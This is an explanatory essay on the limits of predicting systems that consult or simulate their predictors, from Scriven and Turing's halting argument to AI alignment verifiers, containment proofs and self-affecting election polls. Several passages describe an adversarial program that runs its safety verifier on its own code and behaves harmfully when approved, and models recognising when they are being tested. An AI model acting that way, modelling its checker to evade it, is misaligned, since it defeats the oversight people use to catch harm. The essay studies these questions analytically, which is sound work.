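# Limits on predicting a system that can consult or model its own predictor

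## Predictions that reach the system they are about

Some predictions reach the system they are about before that system acts. Voters read polls, and a computer program can run a copy of the program that forecasts it. The system's next action may then depend on the prediction, so a prediction that would have been right if kept secret can turn out wrong. Better data and theories do not always fix this. Logicians encountered this problem in the 1930s, in the theory of computation. Philosophers debated it in the 1960s and 1970s as the "paradox of predictability", mostly in relation to human free choice. It now matters to people who test AI models before release, because many models can distinguish a test from ordinary use.

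In the simplest case, a person decides beforehand to do the opposite of whatever a predictor predicts aloud. If he says, "You will raise your left hand," she raises her right, and if he says "right", she raises her left. Either forecast is wrong once he announces it, even if he knows about her decision and is an excellent judge of what she would have done had nobody spoken. He may still be right if he keeps his forecast to himself.

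The predictor is the person, program or institution that forecasts what a system will do, and the subject is that system. A contrary subject does something other than what it knows the predictor has forecast. The philosopher Michael Scriven called such people "contrapredictive", and had in mind someone who would gain more by proving the predictor wrong than by choosing on the merits. Scriven (1965), *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, calls this a common situation in "cards, business, love, and war". But a contrary subject doesn't need motives, so contrary behaviour is not evidence of free will or of a mind. Rummens and Cuypers (2010) point out in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* that a computer can be contrary if it runs a program that outputs 1 when it receives 0 and 0 when it receives 1.

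### How the prediction gets there

A prediction reaches its subject most simply when the subject learns of it before acting. This makes it a revealed prediction, even if nobody states it. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurance agent turns down a driver's application for collision cover because of his terrible record. The driver understands that the agent expects another accident, drives more carefully, and proves the agent wrong.

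A person can act against a prediction only if it reaches them in time. The 2016 review *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes an experiment by Schultze-Kraft and colleagues in which players earned points by pressing a floor button with one foot before a light turned red. A computer monitored their brain activity for the build-up that precedes a voluntary movement, and turned the light red when it detected one. Players could cancel the press only if the light changed more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement began.

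A subject can also work out the prediction by repeating the predictor's reasoning, which is called a replicated prediction. Nothing has to leak. Scriven's subject suspects that someone has predicted his behaviour, knows or can infer what that person knows, draws the same conclusion, and does something else. Scriven based a theorem on this case, that some human choices are unpredictable in principle. Secrecy, which defends against revelation, may fail here. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) observes that Alice can seal her prediction of Bob's behaviour in an envelope that he opens only afterwards, or send it to him in code and withhold the key. He concludes that self-reference cannot by itself stop one agent from predicting another. That seems right if Bob can only read what Alice gives him, but neither method hides the prediction from him if he can redo her reasoning.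 Whether he can do so depends on what he knows about her and how much calculation he can finish before he has to act.

A subject who learns only that someone is watching has less information to act on. Scriven imagines a man who smirks and tells another that he knows what the second man will do about marrying a certain girl, but doesn't reveal the prediction. The second man cannot reverse a forecast he hasn't heard, but he can use a random device to choose among his *n* options, which cuts the predictor's chance of being right to 1 in *n*. The attention can also change how he behaves.

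Language models under test may be in much the same position. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models transcripts of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Li and colleagues call this ability evaluation awareness and distinguish it from any tendency to act on the difference, which they did not try to measure. A model could recognise every test and still behave the same way in tests as it does elsewhere.

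### The diagonal argument

Suppose predictors A, B and C each forecast which hand each of three subjects will raise. Subject 1 sees predictor A's forecast about it and raises the other hand. Subjects 2 and 3 do the same with predictors B and C, respectively.

| | Subject 1 | Subject 2 | Subject 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A forecasts | **left** | left | right |
| Predictor B forecasts | right | **right** | right |
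| Predictor C forecasts | right | left | **left** |
| What the subject does | right | left | right |

The bottom row is the bold diagonal with every entry reversed. It differs from A's row in the first column, from B's in the second and from C's in the third, so it matches none of them. A fourth predictor could forecast right, left, right and get all three subjects correct, but a fourth subject could then reverse whatever that predictor forecasts about it. The same method works on a list of any length, including an infinite one. This kind of proof is called a diagonal argument. For any predictor on a list, it constructs a case that the predictor gets wrong.

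The method comes from Georg Cantor, who used it to show that no list can contain every set of whole numbers. Alan Turing later applied it to programs meant to determine whether other programs ever finish. Yanofsky, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, derives these results and many others from a single scheme. In most of them, the rows and columns have the same labels, because programs examine programs and sets contain sets. This is why *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) can describe a diagonal argument as comparing an object with its own description.

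The hands example suggests that self-reference is less essential than it looks, since nobody in the table forecasts himself. Yanofsky remarks that even the diagonal is only the most convenient choice, because the proof works as long as every row has at least one changed entry. But each predictor must be paired with a subject that has access to its forecast. If subject 1 never sees A's forecast, the bottom row could be anything, and A might have a perfect record.

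The proof also depends on the fact that reversing a forecast always changes it. If some predictor on the list were right about every subject, its forecast about its own contrary subject would have to equal the reverse of that forecast, which is impossible because reversal swaps "left" and "right". More generally, when a subject learns the prediction made about it, a correct prediction must be a fixed point, meaning that it comes true once the subject has reacted to it. If *f*(*P*) is what the subject does on learning prediction *P*, a fixed point is a *P* for which *P* = *f*(*P*). For a contrary subject with two options, the equation becomes *P* = not-*P*, which has no solution. If the subject always does what it hears predicted, the equation becomes *P* = *P*, and every prediction is a fixed point.

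### Two readings of "can be defeated"

The table supports the conclusion that for every predictor there is some subject it gets wrong. It does not support the much stronger conclusion that there is a single subject every predictor gets wrong, since B and C are right about subject 1, A and C about subject 2, and A and B about subject 3. The two conclusions are worded so similarly that it is easy to think you have proved the stronger one when you have only proved the weaker.

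In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, the philosopher David Lewis and his co-author Jane Shelby Richardson argue that Scriven's theorem needs a premise he did not state. They grant that for any possible predictor there is some possible subject whose choice it cannot predict. But Scriven wanted one subject whom no possible predictor could predict, and this requires the further premise. They trace the problem to an ambiguity in the claim that "both sides can in principle do enough calculation". It may mean that the predictor can outdo any given subject and the subject can outdo any given predictor, which is harmless. It may also mean that each can do enough calculation against the other in the same contest, which they see no reason to accept.

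For computer programs, the gap between the two readings can be proved. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers infinite sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. His predictors are programs that read a sequence so far and guess the next symbol. For any such predictor *p*, another program can generate a sequence that *p* gets wrong at every step. Starting from the empty sequence, it repeatedly runs *p* on the sequence so far and adds the opposite of *p*'s guess. This program need be no longer than *p* plus a fixed amount of code for reversing the guesses, so a short predictor fails even on some simple sequence.

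Every sequence in Legg's class has a predictor that is never wrong, although no single predictor succeeds on all of them. The predictor that is never wrong contains the program that generates the sequence, counts how many symbols have gone by, and outputs the next one. This works even for the sequence that defeats *p* at every step, because the successful predictor can run a copy of *p* and output the opposite of its guess.

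The strong conclusion holds again when the subject is told the forecast and does not have to compute it. The woman choosing between her two hands does the opposite of any forecast she hears, so a predictor who must tell her the forecast before she acts will always be wrong, however much computing power it has. Rummens and Cuypers defend the strong conclusion for this case, in which a contrary subject learns the prediction at a definite moment before acting. A bystander who overhears "left" and says nothing to her can still confidently predict that she will use her right hand.

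### Determined and yet not predictable

Even if prior causes fix what a person will do, it does not follow that somebody with enough knowledge could predict it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines determinism without mentioning predictors: given the way things are at one time, natural law fixes how they go afterward. Finite agents may lack the computing power to predict what will happen, and in chaotic systems small initial differences can grow until a forecast is worthless. Conversely, parts of a world could be highly predictable even if the world as a whole were not deterministic.

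A predictor can have everything he needs to work out what a contrary subject will do and still be unable to tell her correctly. Suppose that prior causes fix everything the woman does, that she raises whichever hand the speaker does not name, and that he says "left" by default whenever he can find no forecast that would come true. She will then raise her right hand. Everybody can work this out in advance, including the speaker, as Rummens and Cuypers note of an example with the same structure. But he cannot correctly announce it to her, because if he said "right", she would raise her left hand. He is an embedded predictor, whose predictions have effects in the world he predicts. An external predictor, imagined outside that world, would not have his problem.

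Most forecasting avoids the problem because the prediction has a negligible effect on what it predicts. Calculating Jupiter's orbit is a physical process that exerts a minute pull on the planet, but astronomers can safely ignore it. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, treats predictions of the tides and the Oscars as similarly harmless, at least when ordinary forecasters make them. She contrasts these with elections, where a published forecast affects who votes, and with the stock market, where investors act on one another's predictions.

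### What to ask of each case

How much a predictor can achieve depends first on how the subject gets access to the prediction. Sealing the prediction in an envelope works well if the subject must wait for an announcement, but poorly if the subject can work out the prediction by replicating the predictor's reasoning. A subject that knows only that someone is watching has no particular prediction to defy.

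The computing power of the predictor and the subject hardly matters when the subject is given the prediction, but it may be decisive when the subject has to replicate the prediction. Predictors also face a limit. Legg proves that a program able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity, measured by the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence, must itself be roughly that complex or more.

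The third question is how the subject responds to the prediction. It may do the opposite, conform, act at random or ignore the prediction. The same announcement can be bound to fail if the subject does the opposite, and self-fulfilling if it conforms.

A vague prediction such as "She will raise one hand or the other" is safe to announce but conveys little information. Scriven makes the general point that confidence goes up as content goes down, and he denies that predicting percentages would keep a subject from falsifying the prediction. If the predictor announces that a subject will choose from the first half of the options *r* percent of the time, a contrary subject can do so 100 − *r* percent of the time instead. This rule fails at *r* = 50, which is a fixed point, so a subject set on falsifying a forecast of an even split would need another rule.

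## Turing's halting argument and the program that checks for harm

If the predictor is a program, a contrary subject can run a copy of it to learn the prediction, then do the opposite. Logicians have used subjects of this kind to prove that no program can answer certain questions correctly about all programs. Some computer scientists now apply these proofs to AI, and argue that nobody could build a perfect test for whether a highly capable system will do harm. The classical theorems are not in dispute, but their implications for a system that somebody might actually build are less clear, and usually weaker than the papers' titles suggest.

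### The halting proof

A program halts if it eventually finishes. One that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 halts, and one that keeps adding 1 to a counter forever does not. It is harder to tell whether a program halts if it tries one set of positive whole numbers after another in *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*, with *n* greater than 2, and stops only when it finds a solution. This program never halts because no solution exists, a fact known as Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

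The halting problem is to find a single program that takes the text of any program and any input, and correctly determines in finite time whether the given program halts on that input. Running the given program is not enough. You will find out if it halts, but if it is still running after a year, you don't know whether it would stop the next day.

Suppose somebody claims to have written such a predictor, called HALTS. Anyone can then use it to write a second program:

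```
CONTRARY(p):
    if HALTS(p, p) = "halts":          loop forever
    if HALTS(p, p) = "runs forever":   stop
```

CONTRARY takes the text of a program *p*, uses HALTS to find out what *p* would do if it received its own text as input, and does the opposite. A program can take its own text as input; for example, a spell-checker can check the file that contains its own code.

When CONTRARY is run on its own code, it first uses HALTS to predict whether it will halt. If HALTS returns "halts", CONTRARY loops forever, and if HALTS returns "runs forever", CONTRARY stops, so HALTS is wrong in both cases. The argument assumes nothing about how HALTS works, so it applies to every program proposed as a halting checker, and the halting problem is therefore undecidable.

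Textbooks usually credit this proof to Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that the paper contains neither the proof nor the word "halt". Turing's machines were meant to run forever, printing the digits of a number. He proved that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine will keep printing digits forever, and then that none can determine whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a given symbol. The symbol-printing problem and the halting problem are easy to convert into each other. Stephen Kleene published the familiar self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis gave the problem its name. Hamkins and Nenu still think it fair to give Turing qualified credit, since he defined the machines, numbered their programs and devised the universal machine, which can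 run any program from its description.

The proof rules out a predictor that always answers correctly, but it allows one that is never wrong and sometimes fails to answer. If HALTS is such a predictor and runs on CONTRARY, either answer would be false, so it computes forever without giving one. CONTRARY, which is waiting for the answer, never halts either. Anyone who knows that HALTS makes no mistakes can therefore correctly predict that CONTRARY will run forever, although HALTS can never output that prediction. Like the bystander who overhears "left", this person can be right because the subject does not consult them.

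### Programs that contain their own description

CONTRARY needs somebody to supply its own text as input. Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can do without this help, because it can construct its own text. At first sight this looks impossible, since a program that contained a complete copy of itself would have to be longer than itself. The trick is to store only part of the text and use that part twice. It works in English too:

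> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction will print the whole instruction, including the part in quotation marks.

Kleene's recursion theorem applies to any procedure *Q* that takes a program's text and an input. For each *Q*, there is a program *e* that, on any input *y*, does exactly what *Q* does on (*e*, *y*). A programmer can therefore write "take my own text and do the following with it", and some program will carry this out.

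1. For any program text *x*, let *s*(*x*) be the text of the program "on input *y*, run *x* on (*x*, *y*)". Producing *s*(*x*) from *x* is a mechanical job.
2. Let *n* be the program that, on input (*x*, *y*), runs *Q* on (*s*(*x*), *y*).
3. Let *e* be *s*(*n*). Running *e* on *y* means running *n* on (*n*, *y*), which means running *Q* on (*s*(*n*), *y*). But *s*(*n*) is *e*.

A program running on an ordinary computer has an easier way to get its own text. It can copy the text out of the computer's memory, as Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) observe in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*.

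The recursion theorem extends the halting proof to almost any question about what programs do. Call a property behavioural if two programs that always give the same outputs for the same inputs either both have it or both lack it. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that every behavioural property is undecidable unless all programs have it or none do, a result known as Rice's theorem. Suppose a program CHECK could always decide whether a program has some such property. Let *A* be a program that has the property and *B* a program that lacks it. A third program can obtain its own text, run CHECK on it, and behave exactly like *B* if CHECK answers "has it" and exactly like *A* otherwise. CHECK is wrong about this third program, so CHECK cannot exist. The theorem therefore covers "Does it ever print the letter X?" and "Does it compute squares?", but not "Is its text shorter than a hundred lines?",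 which can be settled by counting.

Melo and colleagues use the same construction against any program that is supposed to verify whether an AI system is aligned, meaning that its outputs always satisfy a given standard. Their adversary runs the verifier on its own code and produces an unacceptable output if the verifier approves it. They compare it to an author who looks herself up in a library catalogue that lists which books will have sequels, then does the opposite of what the entry predicts. A librarian could stop the author by locking the catalogue away, but the adversary contains its own copy of the verifier and can run it to get the prediction.

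To act as the adversary, a real AI system would have to obtain a copy of the verifier or work out what it does. Rice's theorem requires only that such an adversary exist among all possible programs. Whether a developer's actual system resembles it is a separate question, and keeping the verifier secret may well make that less likely.

### Predictors with a limited number of steps

So far the predictor has had no time limit. Suppose instead that it must predict within 1,000 steps whether a program will output 0 or 1. It runs the program for as long as it can and reports the output. If the program has not finished in time, it answers 0.

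Program A obtains its own text, runs the 1,000-step predictor on it, and outputs the opposite digit. If the extra work takes 100 steps, program A needs a total of about 1,100 steps. The predictor runs out of time before program A finishes, so the predictor answers 0 and program A then outputs 1.

A predictor with 2,000 steps correctly predicts program A by running it until it outputs 1, after about 1,100 steps. Program B runs this predictor on program B's own code and outputs the opposite answer after about 2,100 steps, so the predictor gets it wrong. A 4,000-step predictor gets program B right but gets program C wrong, because program C uses the same method against the 4,000-step predictor.

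| | Program A (about 1,100 steps) | Program B (about 2,100 steps) | Program C (about 4,100 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-step predictor | answers 0 | answers 0 | answers 0 |
| 2,000-step predictor | answers 1 | answers 0 | answers 0 |
| 4,000-step predictor | answers 1 | answers 1 | answers 0 |
| Actual output | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These figures assume that the predictor takes one step to simulate each step of the program. Real simulation takes more steps, so the 2,000 might have to be 5,000 or 20,000, but some finite number is always enough. Each side can therefore outdo any given opponent, in the harmless sense that Lewis and Richardson allowed.

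Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, proves a general result of this kind, using a method that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. Lloyd considers "deciders" that must answer yes or no within a time limit *T*, where silence counts as no. For example, a dog that has not decided to flee by a certain point must fight. One program can predict all these deciders by running each one until the limit, but no program can always do so within *T*. If one could, a decider could consult it about itself and give the opposite answer, also within *T*. The program would then be wrong about that decider, which contradicts the assumption that it predicts them all. Hartmanis and Stearns showed that a time proportional to *T*² is enough to compute the reversed answers.

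So a general method for predicting deciders must sometimes take longer than the deciders do. Lloyd goes further and writes that anyone who wants to predict our decisions must use, on average, at least as much computational effort as we use to make them. His theorem does not support this, because it concerns the worst case for a method that has to handle every decider, and easy cases may be very common. A man who agonises over the menu for ten minutes but always orders the fish is easy for his friends to predict. Similarly, a predictor that always answers 1, without examining the program, is right about programs A, B and C in the table above in a single step, though it is wrong about its own defeater, which outputs 0.

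### A program that runs a computation and then does harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) made the best-known application of these results to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They define a superintelligence as a system smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and represent it as a program *R* whose input *D* is the state of the world. The function *Harm*(*R*, *D*) determines whether running *R* on *D* would harm humans. A second function, *Control*(*R*, *D*), blocks the run if it would and allows it otherwise.

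Their proof that nobody can write *Harm* uses a program called *HaltHarm*. It takes any program *T* and any input *I*, and does two things:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    run HarmHumans
```

*HarmHumans* is a routine that harms people and takes a finite time. *T* harms nobody while it runs, because by assumption it has no contact with the outside world. *HaltHarm* therefore harms people if *T* halts on *I*, and never reaches *HarmHumans* if *T* runs forever. If *Harm* existed, anyone could find out whether *T* halts on *I* by using *Harm* to check whether *HaltHarm* would harm humans when given *T* and *I*. *Harm* would then solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so *Harm* cannot exist.

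Mathematicians call this a reduction. *HaltHarm* never consults *Harm* and would behave the same if nobody tried to predict it, so it is not a contrary subject. The contrary program appears in the proof that halting is undecidable, which this reduction relies on. *HaltHarm* isn't intelligent either. If its second line printed a soup recipe instead, the same proof would show that no program can tell whether an arbitrary program will print one.

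To extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues therefore need further assumptions. They suppose that *R* can run any program, that the state of the world may contain any program and input for it to run, and that it can harm humans. A single AI system could then act as *HaltHarm* with any *T* and any *I*. They conclude that containment is "incomputable".

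They also concede that approximate methods remain possible, with an error rate that may be arbitrarily small but not zero. They note that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day and are confident that it won't. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They may be right, but their doubt is based on what a superintelligence would be like, not on the theorem.

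### Real systems stop

The halting problem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory and time, which real computers lack. A computer with finite memory and no outside input must eventually halt or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself. In principle, running it for long enough shows which of these happens. But a machine with a million bits of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number with about 300,000 digits, so this method is impractical in general.

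Melo and colleagues propose that developers build only systems that are certain to stop after a manageable number of steps. Many neural networks already do, because they perform a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations on each input. If the input is *L* bits long, a verifier can determine whether the network ever produces an unacceptable output by running it on all 2^*L* inputs and passing each result to a "judge", a program that returns true if the output is acceptable and false if it isn't.

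If the verifier works by running the program it checks, an adversary that runs the verifier on itself never finishes, because the verifier runs the adversary, which runs the verifier again, and so on. A developer who admits only systems that always stop has therefore already excluded this adversary.

A prompt of 125 characters, at 8 bits each, has 2^1,000 possible versions to check, or roughly 1 followed by 301 zeros. Melo and colleagues call exhaustive checking intractable and suggest limiting the number of steps to something like 2^80. Even that many would take about 38 million years at a billion steps a second.

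Melo and colleagues' more practical suggestion is to check each output instead of predicting it. The judge examines the output after the network has produced it and before anyone receives it, and the system substitutes a harmless default if the judge rejects it. The network cannot falsify the verdict by behaving differently, because the output already exists. However, the guarantee depends on the quality of the judge, and Melo and colleagues accept that defining the judge is the main difficulty. Whether an output is harmful often depends on what people do with it later, which the judge would still have to predict.

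Loops cause a further problem. A chatbot normally stops after a fixed maximum of text, but an agent, in which software calls the same model repeatedly, may not stop at all, and a judge that inspects one output at a time has not approved the whole sequence. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the entire agent to stop. They also describe a penalty for running time that eventually outweighs any reward. This is much weaker than a counter because it works only if the system really maximises the formula its designers wrote down, and whether a trained system does so is the question they set out to make decidable. As they acknowledge, stopping does not make a system aligned. A program can do a lot of damage before it stops.

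Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies to them. He grants that exhaustive search can settle the question for any one finite system, although it may take impractically long in the worst case. He denies that this helps with a system that rewrites itself, because a certificate for today's version would have to cover whatever version comes next. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list all the statements of first-order logic that hold in every finite structure. It is therefore impossible to give a guarantee that covers all finite machines at once.

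The set of all finite machines is infinite, because their size has no upper limit. If developers cap a system's memory and running time, it can turn into only finitely many others, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem no longer applies. Gumbau Mezquita's proof assumes self-modification without a cap. He shows that for some such rules of self-modification, no program can tell, for every system, whether its safety status will survive the next change. But he accepts that his impossibility result "simply does not apply" if developers allow only a small, fixed set of changes, which would somewhat limit the system's ability to improve itself. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Both hold that a single capped system can be checked in principle, and neither has a practical way to check a large one exhaustively.

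Gumbau Mezquita has another theorem that looks more relevant to testing. For any checker that examines a system's behaviour on finitely many inputs and passes it if all of them are fine, some system behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on all the rest. This is true, and it matters when a developer reports a perfect test score. He calls the argument diagonal "in the exact sense" of Cantor and Turing, which seems wrong. Cantor's new sequence differs from every row at a place inside the table, whereas this system misbehaves only on inputs the checker did not examine, and it does not reverse a prediction about itself. The theorem also covers only checkers that sample behaviour. A checker that reads the program can sometimes deal with infinitely many inputs at once, for example when the whole program is "print 0" and no tests are needed.

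### Refusing whatever the checker cannot verify

A checker can avoid passing any harmful program without sorting all programs into harmful and harmless. It can pass a program only when it finds a proof that the program is safe, and refuse everything else. Neither Turing's theorem nor Rice's rules out such a checker. A checker that refuses every program would also meet this standard, but it would be useless.

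A contrary program runs a cautious checker on its own code, does harm if the checker passes it, and otherwise prints "hello" and stops. The checker cannot pass this program without making a mistake, so it refuses. If someone had run the program anyway, it would have printed "hello", so the refusal was unnecessary but caused no harm. The diagonal argument shows only that a cautious checker must refuse some harmless programs.

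Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine "containable" only if some strategy blocks it when it would do harm and allows it to act otherwise, so a strategy that is sometimes too cautious doesn't count. In the ordinary sense of the word, though, a superintelligence that nobody ever switches on is contained. They acknowledge this, but object that total isolation would throw away the benefits of the technology. Their theorem is that no program can block every harmful run while allowing every harmless one, which is a real limit but a much milder one than the title's "cannot be contained".

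Undecidability does not establish how restrictive a cautious checker would be. In ordinary software, the restrictions are often tolerable. Automatic tools have proved that certain routines in Windows device drivers always finish, and engineers use formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, in safety-critical work such as train scheduling. Another method, proof-carrying code, requires the supplier of a program to attach a proof of safety, so the checker only has to go through the proof line by line, which is quick. Gumbau Mezquita points out that an AI agent under this rule could not take a safe action if the proof were too long.

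Alfonseca and colleagues think such techniques are useless for superintelligence because its programs would be written in general-purpose languages and take the state of the world as input. The language can't be the obstacle, since programmers write device drivers in general-purpose languages too. The input is a better reason for pessimism. Proving that a program never harms humans requires a precise statement of what counts as harm and how the world responds to the program's outputs, and nobody knows how to provide either. The system may also consist of billions of numbers produced by training, which no engineer arranged with a proof in mind. These difficulties are serious, but they don't follow from Turing's argument. They would remain even if the halting problem were solvable, and research might reduce them, though it can't make the halting problem solvable.

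### One program and all programs

A question is undecidable only if it covers infinitely many cases. For one program and one input, the answer is either yes or no, so either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" is correct. This doesn't show which program is correct, but it does show that undecidability doesn't prevent anyone from finding out.

Alfonseca and colleagues provide a good illustration, although they use it to show how hard containment would be. A busy beaver is a simple machine with *n* internal states that starts on a blank tape and halts after leaving as many symbols on it as any such machine can. No program can recognise busy beavers for every *n*. When they wrote, nobody knew the answer even for *n* = 5. The record-holder left 4,098 symbols after 47,176,870 steps, but about 40 machines seemed to run forever and nobody had proved that they did. In 2024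 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, resolved the last of these machines and confirmed the record in a computer-checked proof, though the general problem remains undecidable.

A question about a single program can also be undecidable, however, which qualifies the point that a theorem about all programs does not cover a given one. Davis's 1958 version of the halting problem concerned a single machine with many possible starting conditions. If the machine is universal, no program can determine in every case whether it will halt. Similarly, if one fixed AI system can run anything it receives, no program can determine for every input whether it will lead the system to do harm. Alfonseca and colleagues use their assumption about *R* in this way, which answers the simplest form of the objection.

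A developer would probably ask first whether the system does harm on any input at all. Under the argument's assumptions it does, because some input makes it run a short program that halts, after which it harms people. The developer can therefore decide against releasing it without solving the halting problem. But nobody can have a perfect list of the inputs on which such a system would be harmless.

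It is a larger mistake to infer that every sufficiently powerful system will behave unpredictably. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* draws this conclusion from Turing's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the related result that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. An ordinary laptop is also powerful in this sense, since it can run any program that fits in its memory. Some questions about what it could do are intractable, but it usually behaves predictably in everyday use.

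### Must a predictor be as smart as its subject?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives a much shorter argument in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He asks whether people could "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a superintelligence whose goals they know. Anyone who could do this could make the same decisions as the superintelligence, and would therefore be as smart. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

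The argument that no lesser intelligence can predict a superintelligence gets its contradiction from the definition of "superintelligence" and the premise that whoever can predict a decision is as smart as whoever makes it. It is not a diagonal argument, because it doesn't construct anything out of the predictor, and the superintelligence need not know about the prediction or respond to it. In the halting proof, the subject's intelligence is irrelevant. CONTRARY is its predictor, HALTS, with a couple of lines added, and it would defeat HALTS however sophisticated HALTS was.

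The premise has some merit. If you could always predict the world's best chess player's next move, unaided and in time, you could play as well as she does. Yampolskiy cites the developers of Deep Blue and AlphaZero, who could predict that their programs would play to win but not which moves they would make.

But anyone with a second copy of Deep Blue, with identical settings and the same computing time, could find its next move by running the copy, even without knowing the rules of chess. Yampolskiy might answer that a person with such a copy is, in the relevant sense, as smart as the program. In that case his conclusion applies only to people without computers, and it sets no limit on a safety test, which would certainly use them. Similarly, if a system is smarter partly because it is faster, somebody with enough time and paper could work through its program and reach the same decision,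 though centuries too late. The limit here is the number of steps the predictor can carry out, so a predictor that can carry out more steps can overcome it.

The premise also fails for single decisions, since a beginner can predict a grandmaster's move when only one move is legal. The premise is plausible only for all of a system's decisions together, and then the conclusion is only that a person will get at least one of them wrong. Yampolskiy accepts that people may still predict better than chance, and that the outcome of a system's actions may be easier to foresee than the actions. He also reports that a system less capable than a human can be unpredictable if it searches among options that people find hard to think about. This is surely correct, and it suggests that being smarter is not what makes a system hard to predict.

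Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility" would follow only if safety required someone to predict each action. Programmers can guarantee that a chess engine never makes an illegal move by adding a routine that rejects any move outside the rules, without knowing which legal move the engine will choose. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody has written equivalent rules for harm, so such a routine would have nothing to enforce yet.

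## The election forecast that voters read

A Turing-style contrary program does the opposite of every prediction it obtains about itself, but voters seldom react to an election forecast that way. Most vote as they would have anyway and a few change their minds, so the forecast usually shifts the result only a little. A forecaster can therefore try to allow for the shift and publish a forecast that is still accurate after voters have read it.

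Some voters move towards the candidate who leads in the polls (the bandwagon effect), and others towards the one who trails (the underdog effect). Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, attribute the bandwagon effect to mental shortcuts and the underdog effect to concern for fairness. Voters can also shift for tactical reasons. Scriven mentions people who want a candidate to know that he has some support but don't want him to win, and people who abandon a preferred candidate who has no hope of winning to keep out somebody worse. The overall effect may be small. Rochberg (1967), in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, cites a review of research at the time that found some evidence of several small effects on election results but none of a large net effect.

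Predictions outside elections can also change what they predict. If a navigation service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to that road and fill it. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, she is more likely to watch it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would invalidate itself by changing the activity it described. In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, separately replied that a correct public forecast can exist even when people react to it.

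### Allowing for the reaction

Suppose a candidate would win 55% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. The better her prospects look, the more of her supporters drift to the underdog, so that after a forecast *p* her share of the vote is

0.55 − 0.2(*p* − 0.5).

If a pollster forecasts an even split, the candidate gets 55% of the vote, and her share falls by 2 points for every 10 points he forecasts above 50%. If he publishes 55%, he will be wrong, because she then gets 54%. If he publishes 54% instead, she gets 54.2%. For a forecast *p* to come true, *p* must equal 0.55 − 0.2(*p* − 0.5), which gives 1.2*p* = 0.65, so he must publish about 54.17%.

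Grunberg and Modigliani would call 55% the correct private prediction, because it is right as long as nobody who might react to it hears it. The correct public prediction is 54.17%, a fixed point of the voters' response.

The general argument can be shown on a square graph, with the forecast vote share on the horizontal axis and the actual share on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. The two are equal only on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A curve shows the vote after each possible forecast. It starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, because no candidate can get less than 0% of the vote. It ends on the right edge, on or below the diagonal, because no candidate can get more than 100%. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal at some point, and the forecast at that point comes true.

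If *R*(*p*) is the vote share after forecast *p*, then *R*(*p*) − *p* is at least 0 when *p* = 0 and at most 0 when *p* = 1. If *R* is continuous, meaning it has no jumps, then *R*(*p*) − *p* must equal 0 for some *p*, and that forecast is correct. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to several quantities at once, such as the vote shares of five parties.

The argument shows that a correct public forecast exists, but the pollster still has to find it. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction "turn out to be those of private prediction". That seems too optimistic, because a public forecaster, unlike a private one, needs to know how people would react to the forecast. Palacio-Vera points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023) that the forecaster must also know how far people will believe him. If half of the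 voters who would have reacted don't trust the pollster, the 0.2 in the formula becomes 0.1 and the correct forecast moves from 54.17% to 54.55%.

Scriven notes that Simon's pollster succeeds only because he knows how people would have voted without a forecast and how the forecast changes their votes, while the voters know neither. A rich contrary voter could find out both, for instance by paying for his own poll, and then foil the forecast. His own vote could spoil only a forecast that was exact to the last vote, but his wealth might let him influence other votes too.

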